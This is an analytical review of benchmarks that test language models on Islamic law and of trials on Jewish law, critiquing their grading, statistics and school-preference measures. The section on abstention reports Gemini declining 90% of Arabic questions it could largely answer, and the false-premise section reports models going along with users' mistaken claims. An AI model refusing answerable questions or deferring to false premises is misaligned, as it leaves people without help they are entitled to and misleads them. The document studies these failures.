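FiqhQA mostly covers worship (prayer, fasting, ritual purity, almsgiving and pilgrimage), with some questions on marriage and divorce. Atif and colleagues put all 960 questions to six models without giving them worked examples (zero-shot prompting). Two are commercial models, GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. The other four are small models that anyone can download: Fanar and ALLaM, which their developers built for Arabic and English, and the multilingual Aya Expanse and Gemma 2.

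GPT-4o then graded the answers from 1 (wholly wrong) to 3 (fully correct), with 2 for answers that were incomplete or partly wrong. The table shows the percentage of answers that scored 3 for the three best models, and its last column shows the percentage that scored 1.

| Model and language | Maliki | Hanafi | Shafi'i | Hanbali | All schools | Wholly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, English | 37 | 56 | 41 | 49 | 46 | 17 |
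| Gemini 2.0 Flash, English | 34 | 50 | 36 | 42 | 41 | 16 |
| Fanar, English | 35 | 35 | 42 | 35 | 37 | 26 |
| GPT-4o, Arabic | 26 | 30 | 29 | 28 | 28 | 19 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Arabic | 17 | 31 | 28 | 26 | 26 | 23 |
| Fanar, Arabic | 23 | 31 | 28 | 29 | 28 | 24 |

The other three models got between 15% and 24% fully right in English and between 6% and 9% in Arabic.

In English, GPT-4o scored 19 points higher on Hanafi law than on Maliki law. With 120 questions per school, that gap is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Atif and colleagues suspect the cause is that the web has more Hanafi material. Their results also show a 16-point gap between Gemini's Hanafi and Maliki scores, although they write that Gemini does not share the disparity.

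Another possible explanation is that the Hanafi reference answers are cleaner, which would make them easier for a model to match. The team knew the Hanafi school best and corrected several entries where they noticed inconsistencies or omissions. Cleaner answers can't be the full explanation, because Fanar was scored against the same reference answers and got 35% on both schools. The paper tests neither explanation.

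All six models gave fewer fully correct answers in Arabic than in English, although the rulings came from an Arabic encyclopedia. Atif and colleagues conclude that the models are more reliable in English. GPT-4o's results support a milder conclusion, because its fully correct answers fell by 18 points but its wholly wrong ones rose only from 17% to 19%. Most of the drop was matched by a rise in middle-grade answers. Fanar's wholly wrong answers fell slightly. Gemma 2 was worse at the law in Arabic, or at least at stating it, since its wholly wrong answers rose from 38% to 58%.

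The middle grade is hard to interpret because some good answers also receive it. Atif and colleagues acknowledge that a model often adds relevant information beyond the question, as a mufti would, and that this may lower its score to 2. For example, the reference answer on the absent funeral prayer omits the differing reports from Ahmad ibn Hanbal. A model that mentioned them could get a 2, although the team asks for disagreement within the school in its published prompts.

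The grading also does not account for differences in terminology between schools, such as the Hanafi distinction between wajib and fard. The judge's prompt has no instruction about these differences, and Atif and colleagues list this as a limitation.

GPT-4o wrote FiqhQA's questions and answers, translated them into English, graded the results, and was one of the six models tested. It might therefore match the reference answers more easily, since it had phrased them, and might grade answers in its own style too leniently. Abdelaal and colleagues object that the evaluation is circular because it relies on answers that a single model generated. That is a bit too strong, because people extracted the rulings from the encyclopedia before GPT-4o rephrased them, and people checked a tenth of the grades. GPT-4o also only tied with Fanar in Arabic, the language in which it first wrote the questions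 and answers. Still, its five-point lead over Gemini in English is small enough that another judge might have reversed it.

### Letting the models decline

Atif and colleagues also tested whether models would admit to not knowing an answer, as a mufti is supposed to. They used the three best models and a tenth of the questions, twelve per school in each language. Their basic prompt tells the model to answer "I don't know" at the slightest doubt "or you will go to jail". The strict prompt adds that the person asking will be imprisoned and fined for any mistake, and repeats that the model should answer only when it is very confident. The team adapted both prompts from earlier research on abstention, whose original wording had produced few refusals. They did not publish the prompt for the main test.

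With the basic prompt, Gemini declined 90% of the Arabic questions, answered about 9% correctly and got 1% wrong. It made very few errors but was of little use to anyone who needed a ruling. In the main test, which did not invite it to decline, it had answered 26% of the Arabic questions fully correctly, so it probably declined many questions it could have answered.

The same warning had much less effect in English. GPT-4o never declined, and about 45% of its answers were wrong. Gemini declined a fifth of the questions and got 40% wrong, while Fanar declined a quarter and got 48% wrong. Gemini's published shares of right, wrong and declined answers add up to 105%, so at least one must be incorrect.

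The strict prompt had mixed effects. In Arabic, Gemini still declined 90% of the questions and Fanar declined 84%, while GPT-4o declined 38% and got 30% wrong. In English, GPT-4o and Gemini declined more often, but Fanar declined only 4% of the questions, down from 25% with the milder warning, and got 54% wrong.

The gap between Gemini's 90% in Arabic and 20% in English is far too large for the small samples to explain. Each language had 48 questions, so one answer moves a rate by about two points. FiqhQA has the same rulings in both languages, and Gemini's score in the main test was only 15 points lower in Arabic. Its refusals seem to depend much more on the language of the question than on whether it knows the answer, so a user could not treat a confident English answer as a sign that the model knew the school's position.

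### Choosing among four rulings

IslamicMMLU is less demanding, because the model only has to recognise the right ruling. Abdelaal and colleagues built its fiqh questions from *Jurisprudence According to the Four Schools*, an encyclopedia that Abd al-Rahman al-Jaziri wrote for Al-Azhar University. Three OpenAI models independently extracted rulings from its 2,221 pages, and the team's software kept the version that most agreed on. Another OpenAI model, o1, checked the results against the book, passing 85% directly and rejecting 3%. The rest went through further correction. This produced 2,163 rulings on 797 topics, spread evenly over the four schools. GPT-5.1 then wrote the questions.

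| Question type | Number | What the model has to do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruling identification | 820 | Pick the named school's ruling | The Maliki position on learning sorcery |
| Multi-hop reasoning | 810 | Combine several facts about the law | When do Shafi'is not dislike writing on a grave? (When it is a scholar's.) |
| Component parsing | 790 | Classify part of an act as a pillar, a condition or merely recommended | A Maliki omits the intention when bathing for purity. (The bath is invalid.) |
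| Comparative fiqh | 780 | Identify where the schools agree or differ | How do the schools disagree about shortening prayers on a journey? (Over its legal grade.) |
| No school named | 800 | Choose among four rulings that are all valid | May a previously married woman marry without a guardian? |

On the questions that name a school, the 26 models scored between 45.2% (GPT-3.5 Turbo) and 89.1% (Gemini 3 Flash), where guessing would give 25%. GPT-5.2 scored 85.9% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 84.9%. OpenAI's models helped build this test too, but that gave them no visible advantage. GPT-5.1, which wrote the questions, scored 81.5%.

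Models built for Arabic scored lower than the leading models. The best Arabic model, Fanar-Sadiq, looks up Islamic texts before it answers and scored 77.4%. The ordinary Fanar model scored 74.5%, so the lookup may have helped a little.

Abdelaal and colleagues asked for only a letter, cut off each reply after ten tokens (words or parts of words), and counted any invalid reply as wrong. This makes the marking easy to reproduce, but a reply that begins with an explanation can be marked wrong even if the model would have gone on to give the correct letter. They do not report how often this happened.

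The ten-token limit might have lowered Claude Opus 4.5's fiqh score, which was 72.7%, twelve points below Claude Sonnet 4.5's. The paper suggests that Opus had difficulty with comparative reasoning, but Opus also trailed Sonnet by between 8 and 14 points on the questions about each individual school. Opus beat Sonnet on the benchmark's Quran and hadith questions under the same limit, so the limit could explain its fiqh score only if questions about legal rulings drew longer replies. Publishing the raw replies would show whether the limit was responsible.

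Some of the paper's figures also disagree. The text gives the top model 76.7% on comparative questions, while the results table gives 80.0%. More importantly, according to the paper, accuracy was measured on 3,200 questions, but the published percentages fit a set of 795. Gemini 3 Flash's 89.06% matches 708 correct answers out of 795, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's 45.16% matches 359. The two models' scores for each school and for comparative questions add up to exactly these totals if the groups contained 203, 199, 180, 178 and 35 questions. If this reconstruction is right, the margin of error on the top score is about two points instead of one, and the comparative scores come from only 35 questions.

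On this test, GPT-4o scored 75.9% on Hanafi questions and 76.9% on Maliki ones, so the large Hanafi lead from FiqhQA's English questions does not appear. The lead was only four points on FiqhQA's Arabic questions. GPT-4o's Hanafi advantage may therefore come from English-language material in particular, though the two tests differ in format and source as well as language.

Abdelaal and colleagues also read through the errors and found that models repeatedly gave another school's ruling when the question had named a school. A believer would find this mistake hard to spot, because many books and websites support the answer and nothing in it looks invented. The paper does not count these errors. A count would not directly show how often models make them in ordinary conversation, because the question writers deliberately used other schools' rulings as wrong options.

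These scores cover only models that the team tested between December 2025 and March 2026. Anyone can submit a newer model for automatic testing on the team's public leaderboard. Gemini 3 Flash already scores 89.1%, which leaves fairly little room for improvement, so future versions of the test will need harder questions to separate the best models.

### Reasons, conditions and false premises

A jurist also has to know why a school rules as it does and how to extend a ruling to a new case. Elmahjub, Qadir and colleagues (2026) tried to test this knowledge in *IslamicLegalBench*. Their benchmark covers contracts, property, family law, torts, crime and finance, and draws on seven schools: the four Sunni ones in the earlier benchmarks, the Zahiri, the Zaydi and the Twelver Shi'i. A specialist in Islamic law read 38 books written between the eighth century and the present and extracted 271 questions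 and answers. The team turned these into 718 English items in 13 tasks.

Elmahjub and colleagues tested nine models, both zero-shot and with a few worked examples in the prompt. They instructed OpenAI's o3 to grade each answer by identifying the core elements of the reference answer and checking whether the model's answer contained them, whatever the wording. A complete answer scored 2, a partly correct one 1 and an incorrect one 0. A refusal scored −1, although the researchers consider refusing better than inventing an answer.

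GPT-5 did best, getting 67.65% correct with worked examples, while Llama 3.1 8B, the weakest model, got 30.96%. These scores are averages, and results varied widely between tasks, as the table shows for GPT-5.

| What the item asks for | Items | GPT-5 correct |
|---|---|---|
| The school, author or century of a book (three tasks) | 146 | 82–92% |
| Whether a book discusses a given topic | 267 | 94% |
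| Whether the author cites another jurist, and whom | 83 | 47% |
| An article or maxim from a legal code | 13 | 62% |
| The conditions for a valid act or contract | 34 | 47% |
| The difference between two similar rules | 21 | 57% |
| A summary of a codified rule | 57 | 58% |
| The reason behind a ruling | 63 | 78% |
| The application of a rule to a new case | 12 | 50% |
| A comparison of different jurists' or schools' positions | 5 | 60% |
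| The general maxim behind a rule | 17 | 71% |

The 67.65% is the plain average of the 13 task scores, so the five comparison items count as much as the 267 items about whether a book discusses a topic. With every item weighted equally, GPT-5's score is 77% (553 of 718). However, 413 of the items are about books rather than rulings. On the other 305, GPT-5 got 178 right, or 58%, which is probably the most useful of the three figures for judging how well it knows the law.

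The topic items also seem to be a poor test of what a model knows about a book. Llama 3.1 8B got 98% of them right when given examples, more than GPT-5, but it correctly answered only 21% of the questions about who wrote a book. A model that doesn't know a book's author is unlikely to know its contents. The most likely explanation is that the correct answer is nearly always yes, and the examples encouraged weak models to say yes.

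GPT-5's hallucination rate was 21.25%, but this does not show how often the model invented law. Most of the rate repeats the error count, because the scoring rules treat every incorrect answer as a hallucination, even one that only puts a book in the wrong century. A partly correct answer also counts if it contains something invented or misattributed. The published results don't follow these rules consistently. On the items about legal maxims, 4 of GPT-5's 17 answers were incorrect, but only one was marked as a hallucination.

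Models did better at explaining the reason for a ruling than at listing the conditions for a valid contract, although jurists consider the explanation harder. Elmahjub and colleagues argue that a model can explain a ruling by discussing general principles, but needs exact knowledge of a text to list conditions and makes up something plausible when it lacks that knowledge. The marking may exaggerate the difference, because a discursive explanation can still contain the core elements, while a list of six conditions gives the model six chances to make an error.

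Their main example is a question about *salam*, a sale in which the buyer pays now for goods delivered later. The task is to list Abu Hanifa's conditions for such a sale according to al-Quduri, an eleventh-century Hanafi. The reference answer lists six, including a known type, quantity and delivery date. Claude Sonnet 4.5 named some of them and added that the goods must be available and that the parties must specify the place of delivery. The judge marked these two additions as hallucinations because they were not in the reference answer. But Hanafi jurists do discuss both requirements, so the fault may lie at least partly with the reference answer, and an automated judge that sees only that answer cannot detect this.

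Worked examples made little difference. Elmahjub and colleagues say that only two of the nine models improved by more than one point, but their results show four: GPT-5, DeepSeek R1, Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 8B. Others got worse, and the average change was about a tenth of a point. The researchers conclude that the models' training data lacks the necessary texts and that developers will have to train them on Islamic legal books. A gap in the training data is plausible, since a few examples teach a model the format of an answer but not what al-Quduri wrote. The study doesn't yet show that more training is necessary, because it gave no model access to the books. Letting a model search them might also help, though the researchers warn that a model without background knowledge may fail to distinguish a binding ruling from a superseded one.

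The benchmark also includes 51 questions with a mistake built in. A good answer corrects the mistake first, as a scholar would. One question asks how a famous Hanafi work exemplifies Maliki methods. Another states that a marriage needs four male witnesses and asks what happens if only three attend. The text actually requires two men, or one man and two women.

With worked examples in the prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each accepted 4 of the 51 false premises. GPT-5 accepted 9, Grok-4 accepted 13, and OpenAI's downloadable GPT-OSS-120B accepted 44. According to the abstract, six models accepted more than 40%, but the detailed results show five. On average, the examples raised acceptance from 37% to 41%, an increase of less than two questions per model.

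Of the 51 false-premise questions, 45 misstate a book's school, author or date and only six misstate a legal condition, so they mostly test knowledge of books rather than law. They do show that some models will go along with a user who names the wrong school, which matters for people asking about a ruling they half remember. Elmahjub and colleagues also report a strong correlation between accepting false premises and scoring badly overall (r = −0.87). Part of that correlation is automatic, because the 51 questions count towards four of the 13 task scores.

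The benchmark is of limited use for comparing schools because the paper reports its results by task. A reader cannot tell whether GPT-5 does worse on Zaydi law than on Hanafi law, which would be one of the more interesting things to learn from a test with seven schools.

### A study of Maliki law

*LLMs and Islamic Fiqh*, a paper from a 2025 workshop at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, concentrates on a single school, the Maliki. The researchers wrote questions from Maliki sources in three areas of law and put them to GPT-4 and ALLaM. GPT-4 consistently did better than ALLaM, even though ALLaM was built for Arabic. Both models struggled with nuanced rulings that depend on context, and the phrasing of the prompt affected their answers.

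Sensitivity to phrasing is a problem for all the benchmarks above. If rewording a question can change a model's answer about Maliki law, a score from one fixed prompt partly reflects that prompt's wording. Wording also mattered in FiqhQA's abstention trials, where a sterner warning made Fanar decline less often in English.

The researchers recommend adapting models to the subject or letting them retrieve sources. The reported findings do not show whether a prompt that sets out the school's own principles would also improve the answers. Maliki jurists, for instance, give weight to the practice of Medina, and a model might reason better if the prompt said so. Even a helpful prompt would be unlikely to supply a ruling that the model had never learned, because two jurists who share a method can still reach different results.

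### What one stored answer can measure

Suppose a tester asks for the Shafi'i ruling on whether touching one's mother breaks ritual purity. The benchmark stores the school's relied-upon answer, which is that it does not. A model that gives the school's minority opinion, that touching her does break purity, gets the same zero as a model that invents a ruling.

Suppose another model answers no because touching a woman never breaks ritual purity, which is the Hanafi rule and not the Shafi'i one. A yes-or-no test gives this answer full marks even though it comes from the wrong school, and has penalised an answer that came from the right one.

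A benchmark with one stored answer per question therefore covers only part of a school's legitimate range, and GPT-4o's 37% on Maliki law in English is best read as a rough minimum. Some of the 23% of its Maliki answers that were marked wholly wrong against the reference may be opinions that a Maliki mufti would recognise. The data don't show how many, but there may be very few, because most FiqhQA questions cover basic points of worship, and a wrong answer to those is more likely to be a mistake than an obscure jurist's opinion.

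The source of the stored answer also matters. The Kuwaiti encyclopedia and al-Jaziri's book both summarise four schools side by side, so they leave things out. Abdelaal and colleagues acknowledge that relying on al-Jaziri limits their coverage of minority opinions, regional variation and modern legal reasoning. Many questions in IslamicLegalBench are instead about what one book says. This makes a single correct answer easier to defend, but a school's position may have changed since the book appeared, as the Hanafi rule on tricked buyers did. Elmahjub and colleagues concede that some questions have several legitimate answers.

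A model can also score well without knowing much about the differences between schools. A model that ignores the name of the school and always replies that the absent funeral prayer is prescribed will get two of the four answers right. On questions where all four schools agree, one correct answer is right for every school. A stricter measure would take only the questions on which the schools disagree and count how often a model gets every school right. FiqhQA has the data for this, since each question comes with four reference answers and the dataset marks whether the schools agree, but Atif and colleagues report only the averages for each school.

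The scores are still useful. A person who asks for the Maliki position usually wants the relied-upon one, and a model that cannot produce it is a poor guide to the school. More advanced tasks, such as explaining when an exception applies, also require knowing what the school ordinarily teaches. If the marking is sound, a low score is therefore more informative than a high one about whether a model can do these tasks.

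The benchmarks could also report more about wrong answers with little extra work. A wrong answer about Maliki law might be a Maliki minority opinion, the Hanbali ruling or an invention, and each needs a different fix. FiqhQA gives all three a score of 1. IslamicMMLU could report how often a question about Maliki law drew a Hanafi, Shafi'i or Hanbali answer, since its records should show which school each wrong option came from. This count would show whether models that miss the named school choose among the others at random or tend to favor one.

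## Which school a model follows when none is named

Someone who asks a chatbot about marriage or prayer may not name a school, perhaps because everyone they know follows the same one. When the schools disagree, a model that gives a single ruling chooses between them without being asked to. A model's default school is the one whose rulings it gives most often in this situation. IslamicMMLU can reveal a default through its 800 questions that name no school, but FiqhQA cannot, because Atif and colleagues tell the model which school to answer for.

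### Four correct options

Each option on these questions is one school's ruling, given without the school's name. One example in the paper concerns a woman who has been married before and wants to marry without a guardian, the male relative who usually contracts a marriage on the bride's behalf.

| Option | School (hidden from the model) |
|---|---|
| Valid; the guardian may only object | Hanafi |
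| Invalid; a guardian is required | Maliki |
| Invalid; the guardian is a pillar of the contract | Shafi'i |
| Void without a guardian | Hanbali |

Abdelaal and colleagues count how often a model picks each school's option. They shuffle the options so that a habit of choosing the first one does not favour any school. As a result, a model that knows no fiqh and always replies "A" would look almost perfectly balanced between schools.

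The model gets the same prompt as in the rest of the benchmark and must select "the correct answer" and reply with a letter only, although no single answer is correct here. A mufti would probably ask the woman which school she follows, or explain that the schools differ. A model can do neither in one letter, so the test shows what it picks when forced to choose. Its ordinary replies may be more careful.

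The team also set the models' temperature to zero, which makes a model give its most probable reply every time. A model that is only slightly more likely to choose the Hanafi option on a question therefore gets the same result as one that would always choose it. The shares measure on how many questions each school's option was the most probable, but not by what margin.

### The test against a quarter each

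A model with no preference should pick each school about 25% of the time. Some deviation will occur by chance, and the chi-squared test measures whether the deviation is too large for that. For each school, the tester takes the difference between the observed and expected counts, squares it and divides by the expected count. The sum over the four schools is the statistic:

$$\chi^2 = \sum \frac{(\text{observed} - \text{expected})^2}{\text{expected}}$$

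The test statistic is zero when a model's rulings are split evenly among the schools. With four schools, the statistic for a model without any preference would exceed 7.81 only one time in twenty, the usual threshold for statistical significance.

Gemini 3 Flash, the most accurate model on the benchmark, had a statistic of 0.32. On 800 answers, that could mean it chose two schools 204 times each and the other two 196 times each. GPT-5.1 chose the Hanbali option 35.6% of the time, which Abdelaal and colleagues describe as a significant preference. The models built for Arabic chose the Hanafi option 32–33% of the time.

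With 26 models tested, one or two would probably cross the usual 5% threshold by chance even if none had a preference. The team therefore applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. This lowers it to 0.19%, so each model needs a statistic of at least about 14.9. According to the paper, only Claude Opus 4.5 passes, with a statistic of 16.06.

### Why the figures do not fit 800 answers

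Readers can check GPT-5.1's result by hand. Its Hanbali share, 35.6% of 800 answers, is 285 answers. The paper's text does not give the other three shares, so the calculation below splits the remaining 515 answers as evenly as possible, which gives the smallest statistic consistent with the Hanbali share.

| School | Observed | Expected | Difference | Squared difference ÷ expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
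| Hanbali | 285 | 200 | +85 | 36.125 |
| Second school | 172 | 200 | −28 | 3.920 |
| Third school | 172 | 200 | −28 | 3.920 |
| Fourth school | 171 | 200 | −29 | 4.205 |
| Total | 800 | 800 | 0 | 48.170 |

A statistic of 48 is three times Opus's and far above the corrected threshold. The Arabic models would also pass, because a Hanafi share of 32% on 800 answers gives a statistic of at least 21. So if the team counted 800 answers per model, the claim that only Opus passes is wrong.

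The claim could be right if the team counted far fewer answers. With the percentages fixed, the statistic is proportional to the number of answers, so GPT-5.1 stays below 14.9 only if the count was under about 250. The benchmark's accuracy scores suggest a similar shortfall, since they fit 795 questions, not the stated 3,200. If the team sampled the 800 at the same rate, it counted about 200 answers per model. GPT-5.1's statistic would then be at least 12, which is above the usual threshold and, if its other shares were fairly even, below the corrected one. That would match both of the paper's statements about GPT-5.1.

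That is an inference from the published numbers. Alternatively, someone may have calculated the statistic from percentages instead of counts, which has the same effect as assuming 100 answers. GPT-5.1's minimum statistic would then be about 6, and its preference would be significant only if its other three shares were quite uneven. The 35.6% could also be a misprint. The third version of the paper still says the team measured preferences on 800 questions and doesn't explain the mismatch. Magdy (2026) announced the public ranking in *IslamicMMLU Leaderboard*, a message to a mailing list for researchers on Arabic language technology, and neither he nor the people who replied mention a correction.

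If the true count was about 200, the findings are weaker than they look. Each share would have a margin of error of about six percentage points, so Gemini 3 Flash could have a modest preference that the test missed. The Arabic models' statistics could be as low as 5 to 7, too low for their Hanafi preference to be significant even at the uncorrected threshold. Opus's 16.06 would still be significant. If one school accounted for the whole excess, its share would be about 37%.

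Publishing the four counts for each model would settle the matter. If the team scored only a quarter of the questions, running the rest would take little effort and would show whether GPT-5.1's preference is real.

### The Arabic models and the Gulf

Abdelaal and colleagues suggest that the Arabic models' Hanafi share may reflect training data from the Gulf, "where Hanafi jurisprudence predominates". They cite no source for this, and the Arabian heartland is usually classed as Hanbali, so training data from the Gulf would more naturally produce a Hanbali preference.

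Any preference in Fanar-Sadiq might instead come from the texts it looks up, which may favour one school. *Fanar-Sadiq* (2026), the paper that describes the system, lists wider coverage of the schools as future work. Looked-up texts would not explain a preference in models that answer from training alone, such as ALLaM. Given the doubt about the number of answers, any preference may be slight.

### Do better models have weaker preferences?

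The paper reports that more accurate models tend to split their choices more evenly. The Pearson correlation between accuracy and the size of the preference is −0.38, with a reported p-value of 0.049, just under the usual limit of 0.05. But for 26 models, a correlation of −0.38 gives a p-value of about 0.055, and rounding does not explain the difference. The rank correlation, which compares only the models' order, is stronger at −0.53, and its reported p-value of 0.005 is consistent with 26 models.

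So there is probably some association, but the p-values are calculated as if the 26 models were independent, and 16 of them come from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Models from one company often share training data and methods, so the evidence is weaker than it would be from 26 independent models.

Abdelaal and colleagues suggest that "advanced reasoning may naturally mitigate" preferences among the schools. Broader knowledge would explain the pattern just as well. A weak model may identify only the ruling that appears most often in its training data, and so choose it. A stronger model may identify all four as correct, and its choice could then depend on small differences in wording that have little to do with any school, so its choices would look balanced without any reasoning about fairness. Opus is also a clear exception to the trend, since it has 86.0% accuracy across the whole benchmark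 but shows the only preference that survives the correction.

### Whether a quarter each is neutral

The guardian question shows a problem with the 25% standard. Three of the question's four options treat the marriage as invalid and differ only in wording. A model that considers the marriage invalid can pick any of the three, so over many such questions its answers may be split among three schools. Every "valid" answer counts toward the Hanafi school, because only the Hanafi option treats the marriage as valid.

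Suppose a model has no preference among schools and is equally likely to call such a marriage valid or invalid. On questions like this one, it will pick the Hanafi option half the time and each of the others about 17% of the time. If the Hanafis differed from the other three schools like this on 30% of the questions, and the model chose evenly among the four on the rest, its overall Hanafi share would be 32.5%, which is about what the Arabic models scored. The paper does not report how often each school differs from the other three in the 800 questions, so we can't tell whether this explains the Arabic models' result.

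If a model picks each school exactly a quarter of the time on such questions, three women out of four will still get the answer that their marriage would be invalid. The model's choices are balanced across schools but not across practical answers. A fairer analysis would first group the options that amount to the same ruling, then compare the model's choices with an even split among the distinct rulings.

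There are other candidates for a neutral standard:

- **The number of followers.** The regions where Hanafis predominate have far more Muslims than the Hanbali regions of Arabia. If a model's answers should reflect how many people follow each school, a Hanafi share of 33% may be too low, and GPT-5.1's 35.6% Hanbali share is much too high.
- **The questioner's own community.** A Muslim in Senegal most likely needs the Maliki ruling and one in Indonesia the Shafi'i. A model that used such clues well might have very uneven shares for any one group of users. The benchmark's questions are all in Modern Standard Arabic and give the model hardly anything to go on.
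- **No choice at all.** The model could set out the disagreement or ask which school the person follows. This is arguably the best reply to the guardian question, and the test does not allow it.

An even split also has a drawback for anyone who relies on the answers. Abdelaal and colleagues worry that a Maliki who gets Hanbali-leaning answers may adopt rulings that his own school does not endorse. But a model that splits its choices evenly picks the Maliki option only a quarter of the time, so it will often mislead him too, except where the other schools agree with his. A model that always gave Hanafi rulings would at least serve Hanafis well, and others could learn to allow for it.

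With an even split, the school can also change from one question to the next. A person who asks several questions about the same prayer could then commit talfiq without knowing that the answers came from different schools.

The overall share of answers that follow each school can hide preferences that vary by topic. A model could favour the Hanafis on marriage and the Shafi'is on prayer, and still follow each school in about 25% of its answers. A breakdown by topic would reveal this, but some topics would have few answers. Prayer accounts for 34% of the benchmark's fiqh questions, family law for 20% and ritual purity for 12%, so a sample of 200 answers would include only about 40 on family law.

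### What a default does and does not imply

Magdy's announcement calls the measure "Fiqh school preference", while the paper calls it "bias". "Preference" is the better word because the test contains no wrong answers. The measure covers only these four schools, so a Ja'fari or Ibadi answer is never among the options. Magdy invites others to help add the Shi'i schools.

A model that strongly defaults to one school may still answer correctly for any school the user names. For example, GPT-5.1 could give the Hanbali ruling when no school is named and the Maliki ruling when asked for it. This default would not harm a user who knows to name a school. The model fails if it gives the Hanbali ruling to a user who asked for the Maliki one, and testing for this requires questions that name a school.

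IslamicMMLU's results suggest that when no school is named, a model does not always favor the one it knows best. Fanar and Fanar-Sadiq are among the Arabic models with the raised Hanafi share, but both scored lowest on Hanafi law when the question named a school. Fanar answered 67.5% of the Hanafi questions correctly, against 76% to 79% for each of the other three schools. Fanar-Sadiq answered 71.9% correctly, against 79% to 82%. Better knowledge of Hanafi law apparently does not explain why these models favor Hanafi options.

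A default school is also different from a lean toward reform. Every option in the test comes from al-Jaziri's summary of the four schools' established positions, so a model has no reformist answer to choose. The Hanafi answer on guardians is long established, though it gives the woman more freedom than the others do and is closer to modern ideas about marriage. A model might choose it for that resemblance or because the training data contains more Hanafi texts, and the choice looks the same in both cases.

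Hanafi rulings are not always the more permissive ones, so a high Hanafi share does not show that a model prefers permissive answers. The Hanafi school is more permissive on guardians, but it rejects the funeral prayer in absentia, which Shafi'is and Hanbalis allow, and it classes the witr prayer as a duty. To test for that preference, a tester would have to label each option by how permissive it is and count those labels instead of the schools.

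## Tests on questions of Jewish law

Most of the known trials of language models on halakha ask a model only one or two legal questions, so they can show how it goes wrong but not how often. No benchmark comparable to the Islamic ones seems to exist, but there may be a little-noticed one in Hebrew, since Israeli institutions have been digitising rabbinic texts for decades.

*FaithfulBench* (Kadous, Olsen and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a benchmark in this area, but it tests moral advice. Models respond to personal dilemmas from eight traditions and are challenged once on each answer. Two model judges then score the advice from −1 (against the user's tradition) to +1. The 48 Jewish dilemmas are based on the guide to piety *Mesillat Yesharim*. Five models averaged +0.17 when nothing identified the user's religion, +0.45 when one line identified the user as a practising Jew, and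 +0.77 when the prompt contained a one-page guide to Jewish counsel. With the guide, four of the models scored between +0.93 and +0.98, but the fifth, Qwen3-235B, scored +0.01.

Kadous and colleagues decided against building the Jewish part of their test on the Shulchan Aruch. They argue that no legal code gives an accurate verdict without its commentaries and responsa, and that using a code would turn every dilemma into a legal question. Their prompt describes the user as a Jew but names no movement or custom. Where authorities disagree, they defer to the user's own rabbi. A test of named schools would have to score answers to those questions.

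### A priest in a same-sex marriage

A kohen, or priest, is a man descended through his father's line from Aaron, the first high priest. Kohanim bless the congregation at certain services. In *AI and Jewish Law*, Broyde (2025) asked ChatGPT 4.0 whether a kohen in a same-sex marriage may give this blessing, given that halakha forbids sex between men. Broyde is a law professor at Emory University and a former director of the Beth Din of America, an Orthodox rabbinical court. He chose the question because almost nobody had written about it, so the model could not simply repeat a published answer.

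Broyde had just concluded, in a Hebrew article for the journal *Tehumin*, that the law permits the blessing and that a rabbi could forbid it only as an exceptional measure demanded by the times. He gave ChatGPT the article's source passages piece by piece to translate. Then he asked it for about 500 words on whether the man may give the blessing "as a matter of halacha".

The model's answers name four of the works he uploaded. *Shulchan Aruch HaRav* is the Chabad code, *Yalkut Yosef* follows Ovadia Yosef, and the other two, *Aruch HaShulchan* and *Piskei Teshuvot*, are Ashkenazi. None of the passages mentions same-sex marriage, so the model had to work out which of their categories the case belongs to. Its first answer reasoned as follows:

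1. A priest who sins may generally still give the blessing. Nobody should tell a sinner to add to his sins by neglecting a commandment as well, and the blessing comes from God, whatever the priest's own merits.
2. There are exceptions. A priest who publicly breaks the Sabbath counts as a non-Jew for this purpose, and a priest who marries a woman forbidden to priests loses his priestly duties.
3. Sex between men is a serious transgression, but the law does not attach a change of status to it as it does in those two cases.
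4. The priest therefore "may technically still be allowed" to give the blessing.

The model then produced a hedged answer: many Orthodox rabbis might forbid the blessing because the sin is severe, while more liberal movements might allow it.

Broyde regenerated the answer and thought the second version was better. It made the third step more precise by pointing out that the ban on sex between men applies to all Jewish men and is not one of the special laws for priests. But he thought it wrongly presented *Yalkut Yosef* as complicating the more permissive sources. He reads *Yalkut Yosef*, *Aruch HaShulchan* and *Piskei Teshuvot* as all permitting the blessing unless the priest is in a relationship forbidden specifically to priests.

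### The conclusion changed with the request

Broyde asked for three more versions, and his colleague Paul Wolpe put the question to the model from a separate account without uploading any sources.

| Request | Conclusion | Uploaded works named |
|---|---|---|
| About 500 words | The blessing may technically be allowed | All four |
| The same, regenerated | He may still have the right, but a rabbi must decide | All four |
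| "Even more complex analysis" | The sources give no definitive answer | Three |
| About 2,500 words | Many authorities would probably consider him ineligible | None |
| The strongest case for prohibition | There are strong reasons to forbid it | None |
| Wolpe's request, with no sources uploaded | It depends on the community | None |

When asked for a 2,500-word essay on the same question, the model moved from guarded permission to probable prohibition, although the request did not ask it to argue against the blessing. Broyde says the model did "less well" in this essay but does not discuss the reversal. One possible cause is that the uploaded passages no longer fit within the limited amount of conversation that ChatGPT could process at once in 2023. The essay names none of them and relies on general remarks about sin, repentance and compassion.

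In its case for prohibition, the model raised *marit ayin*, the concern that onlookers will misread an act, although none of the uploaded passages mentions it. Broyde notes that the model used the idea as people do in ordinary conversation, while the Talmud uses it more narrowly. He still credits the model for raising it, though a reviewer of his article suggested that the model might have picked it up from an online discussion. The model also cited Berachot 32a for priests disqualified by "various transgressions", but the relevant passage is at 32b and concerns a priest who has killed someone. Broyde does not mention this mistake.

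The "more complex" answer has a similar problem. The model wrote that some modern halakhic authorities think the classical prohibitions might not apply to people who did not choose their orientation. Broyde credits the model with deriving a distinction between homosexual acts and being homosexual, because his sources do not contain one. But the model attributed the view to authorities without naming them, and a stricter grader would have asked for their names.

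### What the sources contributed

Wolpe's run is the most informative part of the study. Broyde calls the answer without sources "almost worthless as a matter of Jewish law". It cited nothing and grouped the possible rulings by movement, with traditional interpretations likely to disqualify the priest and progressive ones likely to include him. If Broyde is right about the law, this grouping misplaces the disagreement, because a traditional reading of Orthodox sources permits the blessing.

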